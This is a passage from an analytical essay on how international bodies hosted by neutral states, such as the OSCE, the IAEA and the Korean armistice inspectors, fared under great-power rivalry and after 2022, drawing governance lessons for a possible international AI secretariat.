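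Roehrlich believes the agency thrived during the Cold War. Reyes replies in his review that it survived, but few people would say it thrived, because its founders never meant it to hold the nuclear powers to account. The agency did not learn of the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl for three days, and then it had to wait for whatever Soviet officials chose to release. A secretariat that collected reports of AI accidents would have the same problem if its members could decide what to tell it.

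### Helsinki: neutral states as drafters

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, brought together 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It opened in Helsinki in July 1973, moved to Geneva that September for drafting, and returned to Helsinki, where the states signed the Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet bloc wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. *Security and cooperation in Europe*, an article in the partisan magazine The Socialist Correspondent, says that Moscow thought the proposal for a conference would do better if it came from a neutral country, and approached Austria, which was unenthusiastic, before trying Finland. If this is right, Finland's role as host began partly as a Soviet tactic.

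According to an OSCE account, every state had a veto and delegates submitted thousands of proposals. Deadlock was therefore a constant danger. Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and Finland worked with Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta as a group of neutral and non-aligned states. They could offer compromise wording, so that neither bloc had to accept its opponent's text. Nuenlist writes that the neutrals are commonly accepted to have played a crucial part in these compromises. Some of the warmest praise comes from their own diplomats, such as the Swiss delegate Hans-Jörg Renk, who wrote that his country had become a central actor. The group's members also used the conference to pursue the group's own interests.

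The hardest test came at a follow-up meeting in Madrid, which began in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The neutral and non-aligned states proposed a draft final document in December 1981, just after Poland's government declared martial law. The talks then stalled and were adjourned from March to November 1982. The delegates agreed on a document in September 1983. Spain joined NATO during the meeting, with no obvious effect on the talks. Malta, a member of the neutral group, delayed the ending for weeks over Mediterranean security, as any state could under the consensus rule. The neutral states were useful in Madrid for their drafting rather than as hosts.

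Many historians think the CSCE process helped to undermine the state system that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hoped it would preserve, though Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, note that some dissent. Even if the process did have this effect, it provides little evidence about permanent seats, because the conference had no standing secretariat until the Cold War was over.

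### The empty chairs in Geneva

Arms negotiators also liked neutral cities. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons alternated between Helsinki and Vienna from 1969, and talks on medium-range missiles in Europe began in Geneva in November 1981. The following summer the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise that went beyond their instructions while walking in the nearby Jura mountains. A quiet host can offer this kind of privacy, though in this case both governments rejected the plan.

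On 23 November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks, a day after the West German parliament approved deploying new American missiles. In December the Soviets also ended rounds of talks on strategic weapons in Geneva and on conventional forces in Vienna without agreeing when to resume. The Swiss and Austrian governments had done nothing wrong and could not have kept the Soviets in the talks.

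Other meetings in neutral cities continued that winter and spring. The Soviet and American foreign ministers met in Stockholm in January 1984, at the opening of a 35-state conference on military confidence-building. The multilateral Conference on Disarmament kept meeting in Geneva, where Vice President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons in April. The Vienna talks resumed in March 1984, and new nuclear talks opened in Geneva a year later. Geneva therefore had both suspended and active negotiations between the same governments, depending on what Moscow was willing to discuss. When Moscow was ready to return, Geneva was still an easy place to meet, which probably avoided an argument about the venue.

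### Korea's "neutral" inspectors

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had a more dangerous job than any of these bodies. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 prohibited both sides from building up their forces, and the commission had to check that they obeyed. The armistice defined a "neutral" nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The United Nations Command, led by the United States, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were Soviet allies. Neither side's nominees could outvote the other's.

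The inspectors began at ten fixed posts, five in each half of Korea, with ten mobile teams in reserve, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. Internal reports described false information and poor assistance from the North Korean authorities. In 1954 the Swedish member told a UN committee that no control had taken place in the North for many months, according to Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a 1956 New Zealand newspaper editorial. Time reported that the teams moved freely in South Korea, but that in the North their Polish and Czech members obstructed inspections wherever there were violations. The Swiss and the Swedes suggested dissolving the commission.

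In June 1956 the United Nations Command ordered the inspection teams out of South Korea. Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reports that the northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send teams south from time to time, and that the command refused. Northern obstruction was a good reason to end the inspections, but perhaps not the only one. The U.S. Department of State published its documents on the withdrawal, *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, in the same chapter as papers on introducing advanced weapons into Korea. Inspectors in southern ports would have complicated that plan. In 1957 the command announced that it would no longer observe the armistice's limits on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in the South the next year.

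The commission still exists. It turned to diplomatic work and helped settle disputes over the armistice, but North Korea stopped recognizing the armistice in 1991, according to Stars and Stripes (2007), and refused to accept the Czech Republic as Czechoslovakia's successor. Five Swiss and five Swedish officers remain at Panmunjom, south of the demarcation line. Their work includes checking guard posts and observing military exercises in the South (Swiss Armed Forces, 2023). An organization can therefore last for seventy years after losing its original function, so counting the organizations that survived would overstate the success of neutral arrangements.

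### Other explanations for survival

The Soviet Union never left the United Nations, although the headquarters were in New York. Soviet diplomats did boycott the Security Council for much of 1950 because Taiwan's government held China's seat. They returned that August, after the Council had approved military help for South Korea, which they would have vetoed if present. The veto gave Moscow a strong reason to attend, wherever the Council met.

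The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev disliked having the United Nations in New York and suggested in 1960 that it might move to Switzerland, Austria or the Soviet Union. The organization stayed, and so did his diplomats. Meeting on a rival's territory could still cause problems. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the states of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane use their civilian airports. He missed that year's General Assembly, but the Soviet Union remained a member.

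By contrast, one planned organization had a neutral seat but never opened. In July 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain asked Austria to host a body that would monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and Austria agreed, as Papers Past's *A-Test Ban Body* reported at the time. But the three governments could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, created no monitoring body. This suggests that agreeing on a seat was easier than agreeing on access. An agreement to inspect AI data centres could run into the same difficulty.

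A narrow, technical mandate, another common explanation, accounts for only some cases. IIASA's scientists avoided military questions and could keep working when relations worsened. The Korean inspectors also had a narrow task, counting troops and weapons as they arrived, but they failed almost at once because both armies wanted to hide things from them. The mandate must also cover a subject on which neither side has much to lose by letting the other watch. Nuclear safeguards met this condition fairly well because they applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Tests of the most capable American and Chinese AI models would be closer to the Korean case.

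IIASA's non-governmental membership gave it a protection that the other bodies lacked, because a private academy could step in when the US government withdrew. McDonald also thinks that having many members helped, and that the institute would have been much less likely to survive with only an American and a Soviet member.

The seat may have mattered too. If the oral agreement of 1969 had held, the institute would have been in Britain, whose member followed the Americans out in 1982. As host, the British government might have worked harder to keep the membership going, or it might have followed Washington, its closest ally, and left the institute looking for a new building during a funding crisis. Austria belonged to neither alliance and had less reason to take sides.

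## What has happened to European neutrality since 2022?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland and Austria stayed out of the war and out of NATO but applied sanctions to Russia. Finland and Sweden gave up non-alignment and joined NATO. Singapore, which has never claimed neutrality in law, imposed sanctions of its own. Russia now says that Switzerland is not neutral, though its negotiators have still gone to Geneva for meetings. The United States and China have kept using Switzerland, Austria and Singapore as venues.

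### How Switzerland joined the sanctions

The Swiss government distinguishes between the law of neutrality and neutrality policy. The law covers the military duties set out in the Hague conventions, including the duty to apply any restrictions on private arms exports equally to both sides. Neutrality policy is everything else the state does to convince other countries that it will keep those duties in a future war. The Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022) describes the policy as more flexible than the law, and treats economic sanctions, the expulsion of diplomats and the treatment of international organizations as matters of policy. The protection of an organization based in Geneva therefore depends on its headquarters agreement and on political choices in Bern, not on the law of neutrality.

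On 28 February 2022 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, adopted the European Union's first packages of sanctions against Russia. It argued that the law of neutrality neither required nor prohibited them. It later adopted most of the subsequent measures but, because of the Swiss view of free expression, declined to ban certain Russian broadcasters. By 2026 Switzerland had sanctioned about 2,700 Russian people and entities and frozen 8.5 billion francs, according to Kommersant's *В Швейцарии 70% проголосовали против инициативы по ужесточению нейтралитета*.

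Critics reply that economic measures can be a way of waging war. Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?* sets out the dispute. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss president in 2022, answered that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral", according to SwissCommunity.

Switzerland treated Russia and Ukraine alike on military matters, which often hurt Ukraine. It closed its airspace to military flights by either country and to flights carrying weapons to them. It refused to send helmets and bulletproof vests for Ukrainian soldiers. Because it had restricted militarily useful exports to Russia, it had to apply the same restrictions to Ukraine, and it used emergency powers to do so. Those powers expired after four years, and Swissinfo reports that replacing them would have required a law imposing formal sanctions on Ukraine. The government dropped the bill after most political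 parties and business groups opposed it, but officials continue to restrict the exports under existing legislation.

The Federal Council also decided not to expel Russian diplomats as a political protest and argued that Russia should in principle remain a member of international organizations. These choices matter more for a shared secretariat than the sanctions do.

### Swiss weapons in other countries' hands

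Foreign governments that bought Swiss arms normally had to promise not to pass them on without Switzerland's consent. In 2022 Germany asked to send Ukraine Swiss-made shells for anti-aircraft tanks, and Denmark asked to send armoured vehicles. Bern refused both and later refused Spain, according to Le Monde diplomatique (2023). The foreign ministry (FDFA) had explained in *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022) that the rule of equal treatment applies even to arms that reach a belligerent through a third country. The government confirmed the policy in March 2023, according to Defensemirror.com's *Switzerland will continue to Deny Requests to Export Swiss-made Arms to Ukraine* (2023).

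The policy left a gap for components. Swiss companies could sell them to European arms manufacturers even if the finished weapon might go to Ukraine, provided that Swiss parts made up no more than half its value. But Germany could not send Ukraine complete Swiss shells that it already held in storage.

European buyers began to look for other arms suppliers. Germany excluded Swiss companies from some tenders, and Denmark and the Netherlands suspended orders, according to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da dengeleri değiştirecek karar*. The Swiss government proposed a temporary power to depart from the export criteria in exceptional cases. Parliament passed a broader reform in December 2025, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament agrees to ease war materiel exports and re-exports* describes. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the change with 54.3 percent of the vote.

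The new rules cover 36 mostly Western countries, including the United States. These countries will no longer always have to promise not to pass Swiss arms on, although Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports* notes that the Swiss government may still demand a promise on grounds of neutrality, foreign policy or security. It may also approve sales to one of the 36 that is at war. Ukraine is not on the list, and supplying it directly or through others remains banned. RMF24's *Szwajcaria dalej neutralna?* reports that the canton of Geneva, where the UN has its European headquarters, voted no, and that the rules are expected to take effect in the first half of 2027.

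Daniel Jositsch, a Social Democratic lawmaker, said the reform meant that Switzerland was no longer neutral, Revill reported for Reuters. The foreign ministry disagrees. Its fact sheet, *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (EDA, 2026), explains that the older statute was in some ways stricter than the law of neutrality, since it also barred exports to countries with civil wars, and that Switzerland's international duties continue to apply however parliament amends Swiss law. The ministry is right about the law, but the government will now decide more cases individually, so a foreign power will find it harder to predict what Switzerland would do in a war.

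### Austria, Finland, Sweden and Singapore

Austria has less freedom than Switzerland because it has belonged to the European Union since 1995. It applied the sanctions on Russia as EU law. The EU adopts sanctions unanimously, so Austria could have blocked them but chose not to. When the EU decided to pay for weapons for Ukraine, Austria used constructive abstention, which let the other members go ahead without it. Chancellor Karl Nehammer flew to Moscow in April 2022, the first EU leader to meet Vladimir Putin after the invasion, but came home without a result. In 2023 Austria and Switzerland both signed up to the European Sky Shield Initiative, a German-led plan to buy air defences together, but neither has moved to join NATO.

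Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023 and Sweden on 7 March 2024. Both had for years called themselves non-aligned rather than neutral and had worked closely with the alliance, so the change was smaller than it looked. Losing them as intermediaries still matters for talks between Russia and the West, since both helped draft the compromises in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act and Finland hosted the 2018 meeting between Trump and Putin. Since joining, Sweden has continued to represent American interests in North Korea, and it hosted a round of trade talks between the United States and China in 2025. Joining an alliance against one power seems to disqualify a state mainly as a go-between with that power.

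Singapore announced sanctions on Russia within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, although it rarely imposes sanctions without a UN Security Council decision. It banned exports of military goods to Russia, restricted sales of electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment, and prohibited its financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks. Ministers said that Singapore, as a small country, has an interest in the rule that larger countries may not invade their neighbours. Most Asian countries did not follow, and Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly states. Singapore had presented itself as a place all sides could trust, but it had never promised to treat an invader the same as the country it invaded.

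### The Swiss vote of September 2026

The Swiss People's Party, a right-wing party with seats in the government, backed a popular initiative to prevent a repeat of 2022. The Swiss Federal Council summarizes what it would have put in the constitution:

- Swiss neutrality is perpetual and armed.
- Switzerland may not join a military alliance or cooperate with one unless an enemy attacks it or is about to.
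- It may not impose sanctions on states at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions through Switzerland.
- It must use its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts as a mediator.

Christoph Blocher, the party's former leader, spent two million francs on the campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. He said permanent, armed neutrality had kept Switzerland out of war for two centuries, and that Russia now saw the country as a party to the conflict. Supporters also argued that a constitutional rule would protect Switzerland from foreign pressure and preserve its credibility as a mediator. The government and parliament answered that the text would leave them too little flexibility to protect the country's security, independence and prosperity.

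On 27 September 2026, 70.15 percent of voters and all 26 cantons rejected the initiative, on a turnout of 47.06 percent, Anews reports. The vote was closest in Italian-speaking Ticino, where 51.75 percent voted no. Moscow had urged a yes vote, but this seems not to have helped the initiative. Rigendinger's interview with the pollster Urs Bieri is titled *'Russia's attempt to exert influence did not go down well'* (2026).

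Swiss voters still strongly supported neutrality itself, although support in ETH Zurich surveys fell from 97 percent at the start of 2022 to 89 percent by June. Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist in Bern, told reporters that voters like neutrality and approve of how the government applies it.

### The reply that neutrality has always been flexible

Foreign minister Cassis said after the vote that Switzerland had applied neutrality strictly at some times and more flexibly at others over about 180 years, according to Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum*. There is plenty of evidence for this. Switzerland joined some of the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935, then withdrew from the sanctions system in 1938. In 1951, mainly under American pressure, it secretly agreed to take part in the Western embargo on the communist bloc. It adopted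 EU sanctions on Yugoslavia during the Kosovo conflict. An article on the academic site E-International Relations treats several such episodes as violations of neutral duties, so critics can cite the same history against the government.

The 1951 embargo only weakly supports Cassis. Moscow accepted Geneva as a venue throughout the Cold War, but this does not show how it would have reacted to publicly announced Swiss sanctions.

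Two later cases show that the Swiss government itself saw a conflict between sanctions and mediation. In 2011 it declined to join the EU's oil embargo on Iran or its sanctions on the Iranian central bank. An important reason was that Switzerland represented the United States in Tehran, and the government valued that work more than full alignment with the EU. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland chaired the OSCE and wanted both sides to see it as a credible mediator, so it adopted only the sanctions tied directly to the annexation and took steps to stop people from evading the rest.

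In 2022 the government decided differently, citing the greater scale of the war and the fact that Switzerland no longer had a special role in negotiations. The foreign ministry wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect Switzerland to play a key part in ending the war, and that it was too early to know whether the sanctions would affect its good offices. Switzerland has therefore long been flexible about neutrality, but in 2011 and 2014 the government used that flexibility to keep a role as a go-between, while in 2022 it accepted the risk of losing one.

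### Does Russia still accept Switzerland?

Moscow put Switzerland on its list of hostile countries and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. After the 2026 vote, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organizations in Vienna, wrote that Russia no longer saw Switzerland as neutral and that this was Switzerland's own choice, according to Fakti.bg's *No bad feelings! For Russia, Switzerland is no longer a neutral country*.

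In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a summit on peace in Ukraine at Bürgenstock, at President Zelensky's request. About a hundred countries and organizations sent delegations, but Switzerland did not invite Russia, which had already dismissed the event. China stayed away, saying that a peace conference needed both sides to recognize it and participate equally. India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa attended but did not sign the final statement. The summit gathered support for parts of Ukraine's position but did not include negotiations between Ukraine and Russia.

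China's explanation may not fully account for its absence, because in August 2023 it sent an envoy to a conference on Ukraine in Jeddah that Russia did not attend either. Saudi Arabia had imposed no sanctions on Russia, which may have made it a more comfortable host. But Jeddah was a lower-level meeting that produced no joint declaration, so China risked less by attending.

Most direct talks took place elsewhere. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met first in Belarus, Russia's ally, then in Istanbul in March 2022, and again in Istanbul for three rounds in 2025. American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in February 2025, and delegations from all three countries met in Abu Dhabi early in 2026. Turkey belongs to NATO and has supplied Ukraine with armed drones, but like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it did not join the sanctions on Russia. Whether a host had imposed sanctions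 seems to have mattered more to Moscow than its legal status or even its alliances.

Russia can evidently set aside its objection to hosts that impose sanctions on it when it wants a meeting. Putin met Trump in Alaska in August 2025, although US sanctions are far heavier than Switzerland's, and Russian negotiators came to Geneva in February 2026 for the next round of talks with Ukraine and the United States. The objection still puts Switzerland at a disadvantage, because Russia can use it to refuse a meeting there whenever it does not want one.

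### What do the United States and China think?

The Federal Council's 2022 report found that views of Swiss neutrality were largely favourable in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, but negative in Europe and the English-speaking countries. This is a government's assessment of its own reputation, though it fits the American complaint that Switzerland was too neutral. In 2023 the American ambassador in Bern, Scott Miller, criticized the re-export ban and said that Switzerland faced its most serious crisis since the Second World War.

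The war in Iran was a harder test of Swiss neutrality. On 13 March 2026 the Federal Council decided that the hostilities amounted to a war between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other. Bluewin reported that Switzerland therefore regarded the United States as a belligerent, although Washington had avoided the word "war". Bern then rejected two American requests to fly over Switzerland and approved three, according to Reuters' *Swiss reject two flyover requests from U.S. for flights related to Iran* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss neutrality and the war in Iran* reports that the rejected requests were for reconnaissance aircraft. A week later the government said it could not authorize arms exports to any country in the conflict while the fighting lasted, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026).

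The United States kept using Switzerland as an intermediary after Bern applied the law of neutrality against it. The Swiss foreign ministry kept a line open between the United States and Iran in consultation with both (FDFA 2026), and the two governments chose Switzerland for talks that June. Fatimah (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that the meeting planned for 19 June did not go ahead that day. Being useful as an intermediary gives a country little protection in other disputes. In August 2025, three months after the American-Chinese trade talks in Geneva, Trump imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, which he later reduced.

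China has published little about how it judges these countries, so its conduct is better evidence. Its vice premier, Liu He, met the American Treasury secretary in Zurich in January 2023. That May, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the two countries' senior foreign policy officials talked for about eight hours in Vienna. Their defence ministers met in Singapore in 2024. All three meetings took place after the host states had imposed sanctions on Russia. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported the September vote without criticism, quoting Cassis and the Swiss newspapers, though a news report is only weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

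None of these hosts has had to choose sides in a war involving China. Switzerland has not adopted the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which may have helped it. If China attacked Taiwan and the EU responded with sanctions, the Swiss government would decide whether to join them, as it did in 2022. The defeated initiative would have given Beijing a firmer promise in such a war, since China could veto any UN sanctions. Austria cannot make that promise while it follows EU sanctions, unless it is willing to veto them in Brussels.

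## What happened after 2022 to organizations seated in neutral states?

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) kept its Vienna headquarters and all 57 participating states after Russia invaded Ukraine. But it lost its largest mission within weeks, and it had no agreed budget from the end of 2021 until March 2026. Most of this trouble came from its consensus rule, which a host country cannot change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, decides by vote and expanded its work in Ukraine during the war. CERN, just outside Geneva, voted to end its cooperation with Russia.

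### How one state can stop the OSCE

The consensus rule would give each state only a modest power if it applied to new projects alone, but much of the OSCE's ordinary work depends on decisions that expire:

- Field missions have mandates that the states must renew, usually every year.
- The budget covers one calendar year.
- The secretary general and the heads of three specialized institutions, which deal with elections and human rights, media freedom and national minorities, serve fixed terms.
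- The states must agree on who will chair the organization each year.

Any state can therefore close a mission or empty an office by withholding its agreement when the date comes round.

The rule has had one exception since 1992, when the states agreed that they could act without a member's consent if it grossly violated its OSCE commitments. They used this "consensus minus one" to suspend Yugoslavia. All the other states must still agree, so Belarus can protect Russia. *Consensus or Collapse* (Kantaria, 2026), a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, advises against suspending states in any case, because the OSCE would no longer serve as a platform for dialogue. It recommends more flexible procedures that would keep operations going during a deadlock.

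### The mission in Ukraine

In March 2014, all OSCE states, including Russia, agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The monitors recorded ceasefire violations in the east and arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water and power lines. The states renewed the mandate each year, most recently until 31 March 2022.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the OSCE's monitoring mission there evacuated its international staff. Russia then refused to extend the mission's mandate, which lapsed. Poland, which chaired the OSCE, looked for a way to keep some monitors in the country, but on 28 April it announced that the mission would close. The year before, Russia had also refused to extend a smaller OSCE mission, which observed two checkpoints on Russia's border with Ukraine. In June 2022, Russia blocked the renewal of the OSCE's project office in Kyiv.

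The mission's Ukrainian employees were in much more danger than its diplomats in Vienna. Shelling killed one of them, Maryna Fenina, in Kharkiv in March 2022. In April, Russian-backed forces detained Maksym Petrov, Dmytro Shabanov and Vadym Golda in the occupied east. A court in Luhansk sentenced Petrov and Shabanov to 13 years in prison for treason, and in 2024 a court in Donetsk sentenced Golda to 14 years for espionage. The OSCE maintained that they had immunity for their official work and was still calling for their release in 2025. Austria can protect the organization's offices and files in Vienna, but it cannot protect a monitor from arrest in Donetsk. An AI agency that sent inspectors to data centres would have the same problem, particularly with inspectors who were citizens of the country they inspected.

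### The chair and the senior posts

The chair calls and leads the regular meetings of the states' ambassadors in the Permanent Council and prepares many of the council's decisions. By 2023 Estonia was the only candidate to chair in 2024. Russia, supported by Belarus, would not accept it, largely because Estonia belongs to NATO and had been one of Ukraine's firmest supporters. Malta, which is neutral under its constitution, offered to take the chair, and the states agreed just before the end of the year. Neutrality was useful here for choosing who would lead the organization rather than where it would be based.

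NATO members had chaired the OSCE before, including Poland in 2022 and North Macedonia in 2023. Finland chaired it in 2025 although it had joined NATO in 2023. The participating states had chosen Finland in 2021, when it was still non-aligned, and Russia would have needed a new consensus to reverse that decision.

The states also struggled to fill the four senior posts. In late 2023 they could agree only to extend the incumbents' terms until September 2024. The posts then stood empty for three months, with deputies in charge, until ministers meeting in Malta appointed successors in December 2024. In an earlier dispute, in 2020, objections from Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey, rather than Russia, led to all four posts being vacant for nearly five months.

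### Money without a budget

The 2021 budget of just over €138 million was the last the states approved before the deadlock. After that the secretariat received monthly allotments, called "provisional twelfths" by officials, of roughly €11.5 million each, based on the 2021 figure. This kept a veto from shutting down the headquarters at once, but prices rose while the allotments stayed the same. According to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026), the shortage of funds made long-term planning difficult and put computer systems, buildings and meeting support at risk.

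Reports differ on who was to blame for the OSCE's budget deadlock. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua writes that Russia had systematically vetoed financial decisions since 2021. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that several states used their vetoes. Azerbaijan, for example, objected to paying for the Minsk Group, the OSCE's long-running attempt to mediate between Azerbaijan and Armenia. The invasion of Ukraine cannot fully explain the deadlock, because the OSCE had already started 2022 without a budget before Russia invaded.

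Russia had also stopped paying some of its contributions. LB.ua, citing Ukraine's mission in Vienna, reports that Russia owed almost €22 million at the end of 2025, or nearly two months of the organization's spending. Under the consensus rule, a state that is behind on its contributions can still veto the budget.

### Working around the veto

The OSCE's supporters found several ways to continue without Russia's agreement. The main one was to ask willing governments for money outside the common budget. In November 2022 the secretariat started a donor-funded Support Programme for Ukraine, which took over much of the work of the closed project office. According to LB.ua, individual states now pay the full cost of OSCE projects in Ukraine, about €10 million a year. The secretariat later set up the Helsinki+50 Fund for the organization as a whole. Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna*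 (2025) reports that 18 countries had promised the fund more than €17 million by December 2025.

Two other methods relied on older rules. When Russia blocked the OSCE's annual human rights meeting in Warsaw, Poland used its position as chair to hold its own conference there in 2022. In March 2022, with Ukraine's support, 45 states invoked the Moscow Mechanism, a 1991 agreement that lets a group of states send experts to investigate abuses without the agreement of every member. Within weeks, the experts reported on violations in Ukraine.

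Workarounds of this kind keep useful work going, but the programmes then answer mainly to the few governments that finance them. Kantaria supports more voluntary funding but warns against letting donors tie it to their own preferences. At the December 2025 meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, complained of the "total Ukrainization of the agenda" and accused Western states of turning the OSCE into a weapon. His government had helped create the situation by blocking the common programmes. His complaint still reflects a real problem, because a rival has less reason to stay in an organization whose active parts it neither pays for nor controls.

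An AI secretariat could face the same choice. If China blocked a joint testing programme, the United States and its allies could pay the secretariat to run one without China. Chinese officials would then have little reason to trust the results.

### The American demand for cuts

At the same December meeting in Vienna, State Department official Brendan Hanrahan told the other governments that the United States would reconsider its participation unless the OSCE made "genuine and immediate reforms". He wanted the organization to cut its annual budget by at least €15 million by the end of 2026, drop what he called ideological projects and return to its core work on security. The United States also made Russia's direct return to the dialogue a condition, arguing that nobody could manage conflicts involving Moscow unless Russia took part. The governments did not adopt a budget at the meeting.

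Switzerland took over the chair in January 2026, and on 19 March the states agreed on a budget of €123.1 million. Diplomats told Reuters that this was about €15 million less than in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*. The OSCE said that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave. The United States got the saving it had demanded, nine months before its deadline. Austrian consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2021 and 2025, so the new budget probably buys almost 30 percent less in Vienna than the 2021 budget did.

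Nobody seems to have been very pleased with the budget. The EU member states (2026) called it far from perfect and said they had joined the consensus because the alternative was to have no budget. They also ruled out further money in the foreseeable future for services whose market prices had caused deficits in the previous five years. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1558th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2026) lists at least six attachments to the decision, including interpretative statements by Britain and Spain. Such statements let a government record its own reading of a decision without blocking it. This is useful in a body that needs unanimity, but it can leave members with different ideas of what they agreed.

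On 27 November the OSCE states adopted a 2027 budget of €123.2 million, an increase of 0.1 percent, and kept the earlier savings. The secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, said the agreement had required difficult measures, including a temporary pay freeze. According to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, wrote that his government had joined the consensus because the drafters took its comments into account. He added that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions, whose political activities Russia distrusts, would stay at its 2026 level.

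### No chair for 2027

A week later, on 3 and 4 December, the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano ended without a decision on who would take over from Switzerland as chair in January. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway had offered to serve. According to Infobae's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026), Russia opposes any NATO country, which rules out Norway. Turkey, a NATO member, rejects Cyprus, and the European Union rejects Georgia.

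In November the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, had proposed that the states settle the chairmanship for several years at once. Each group might accept a chair it liked less if the package also included one it liked. Infobae reports that Azerbaijan would have led in 2027, followed by Norway, Austria and Armenia, but *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, lists all six candidates as part of the proposal. According to Vestnik Kavkaza's *ОБСЕ остается без председателя на 2027 год*, Switzerland said in its closing statement that a multi-year solution had broad support but that the states could not compromise on the names.

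Neither Austria nor Switzerland, the two neutral states closest to the problem, offered to chair the OSCE in 2027. krone.at's *Österreich bietet Übernahme von OSZE-Vorsitz an* reports that Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, offered to take the chair in 2028 or 2029. She said that in 2027 her ministry would already have a great deal of work with Austria's new seat on the UN Security Council. Cassis said that there were no plans for another Swiss year. Small neutral countries have small foreign ministries, and a proposal that relies on them to keep an institution going has to allow for their limited capacity.

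Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss official who closed the meeting, asked for a decision before New Year. He said that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no decisions and no dialogue, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026). Cassis spoke of a "transitional operating mode" but did not say how it would work. UA.News reports that talks were to continue in Vienna within days. If they fail, nobody will have clear authority to call a meeting when 2027 begins, although the OSCE will have an approved budget and a headquarters in a neutral capital.

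Better rules could prevent this. The presidency of the UN Security Council, for example, passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order, so the members don't have to agree on who holds it. The founders of an AI secretariat could likewise give it a chair that rotates automatically and a budget that continues, adjusted for inflation, until the members agree on a new one. A hostile member could still block new work, but it could not end existing work by refusing to agree on a chair or budget.

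The Lugano meeting also gave the states a chance to talk, though neither the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, nor the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, attended. Switzerland had guaranteed that Lavrov could travel freely, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. In a joint statement, Russia and Belarus blamed NATO for closing most channels for reducing tension and said conditions were not right for discussing new conventional arms control.

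Switzerland had made new technology, including AI governance, one of its five priorities for the year. At Lugano, the Swiss chair initiated three joint statements, including one on what new technologies mean for security. Joint statements commit only the governments that sign them, so they do not need a consensus.

### Did Swiss neutrality produce the budgets?

One argument for crediting Switzerland is timing. Other countries chaired the OSCE for three years after Poland without obtaining a budget, but the Swiss obtained one in eleven weeks and another in November. *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* (2026), from Italy's delegation to the OSCE, credits both the Swiss chair's work and the determination of all the states. Switzerland also kept in contact with Moscow. Polyansky said in November that it had maintained normal diplomatic dialogue with Russia during its year as chair (Мамров, 2026,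 *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*). Poland, by contrast, refused to admit Lavrov to the ministerial meeting it hosted in 2022.

But Polyansky also complained that Switzerland mostly followed positions close to the EU's on matters of principle, which fits Moscow's wider view that Switzerland is no longer neutral. If Russia did not regard the chair as impartial, Swiss neutrality can hardly have persuaded it to agree. Malta was also neutral, though it had sanctioned Russia along with the rest of the EU, and Moscow accepted it as chair in place of Estonia. Its year as chair still ended without a budget.

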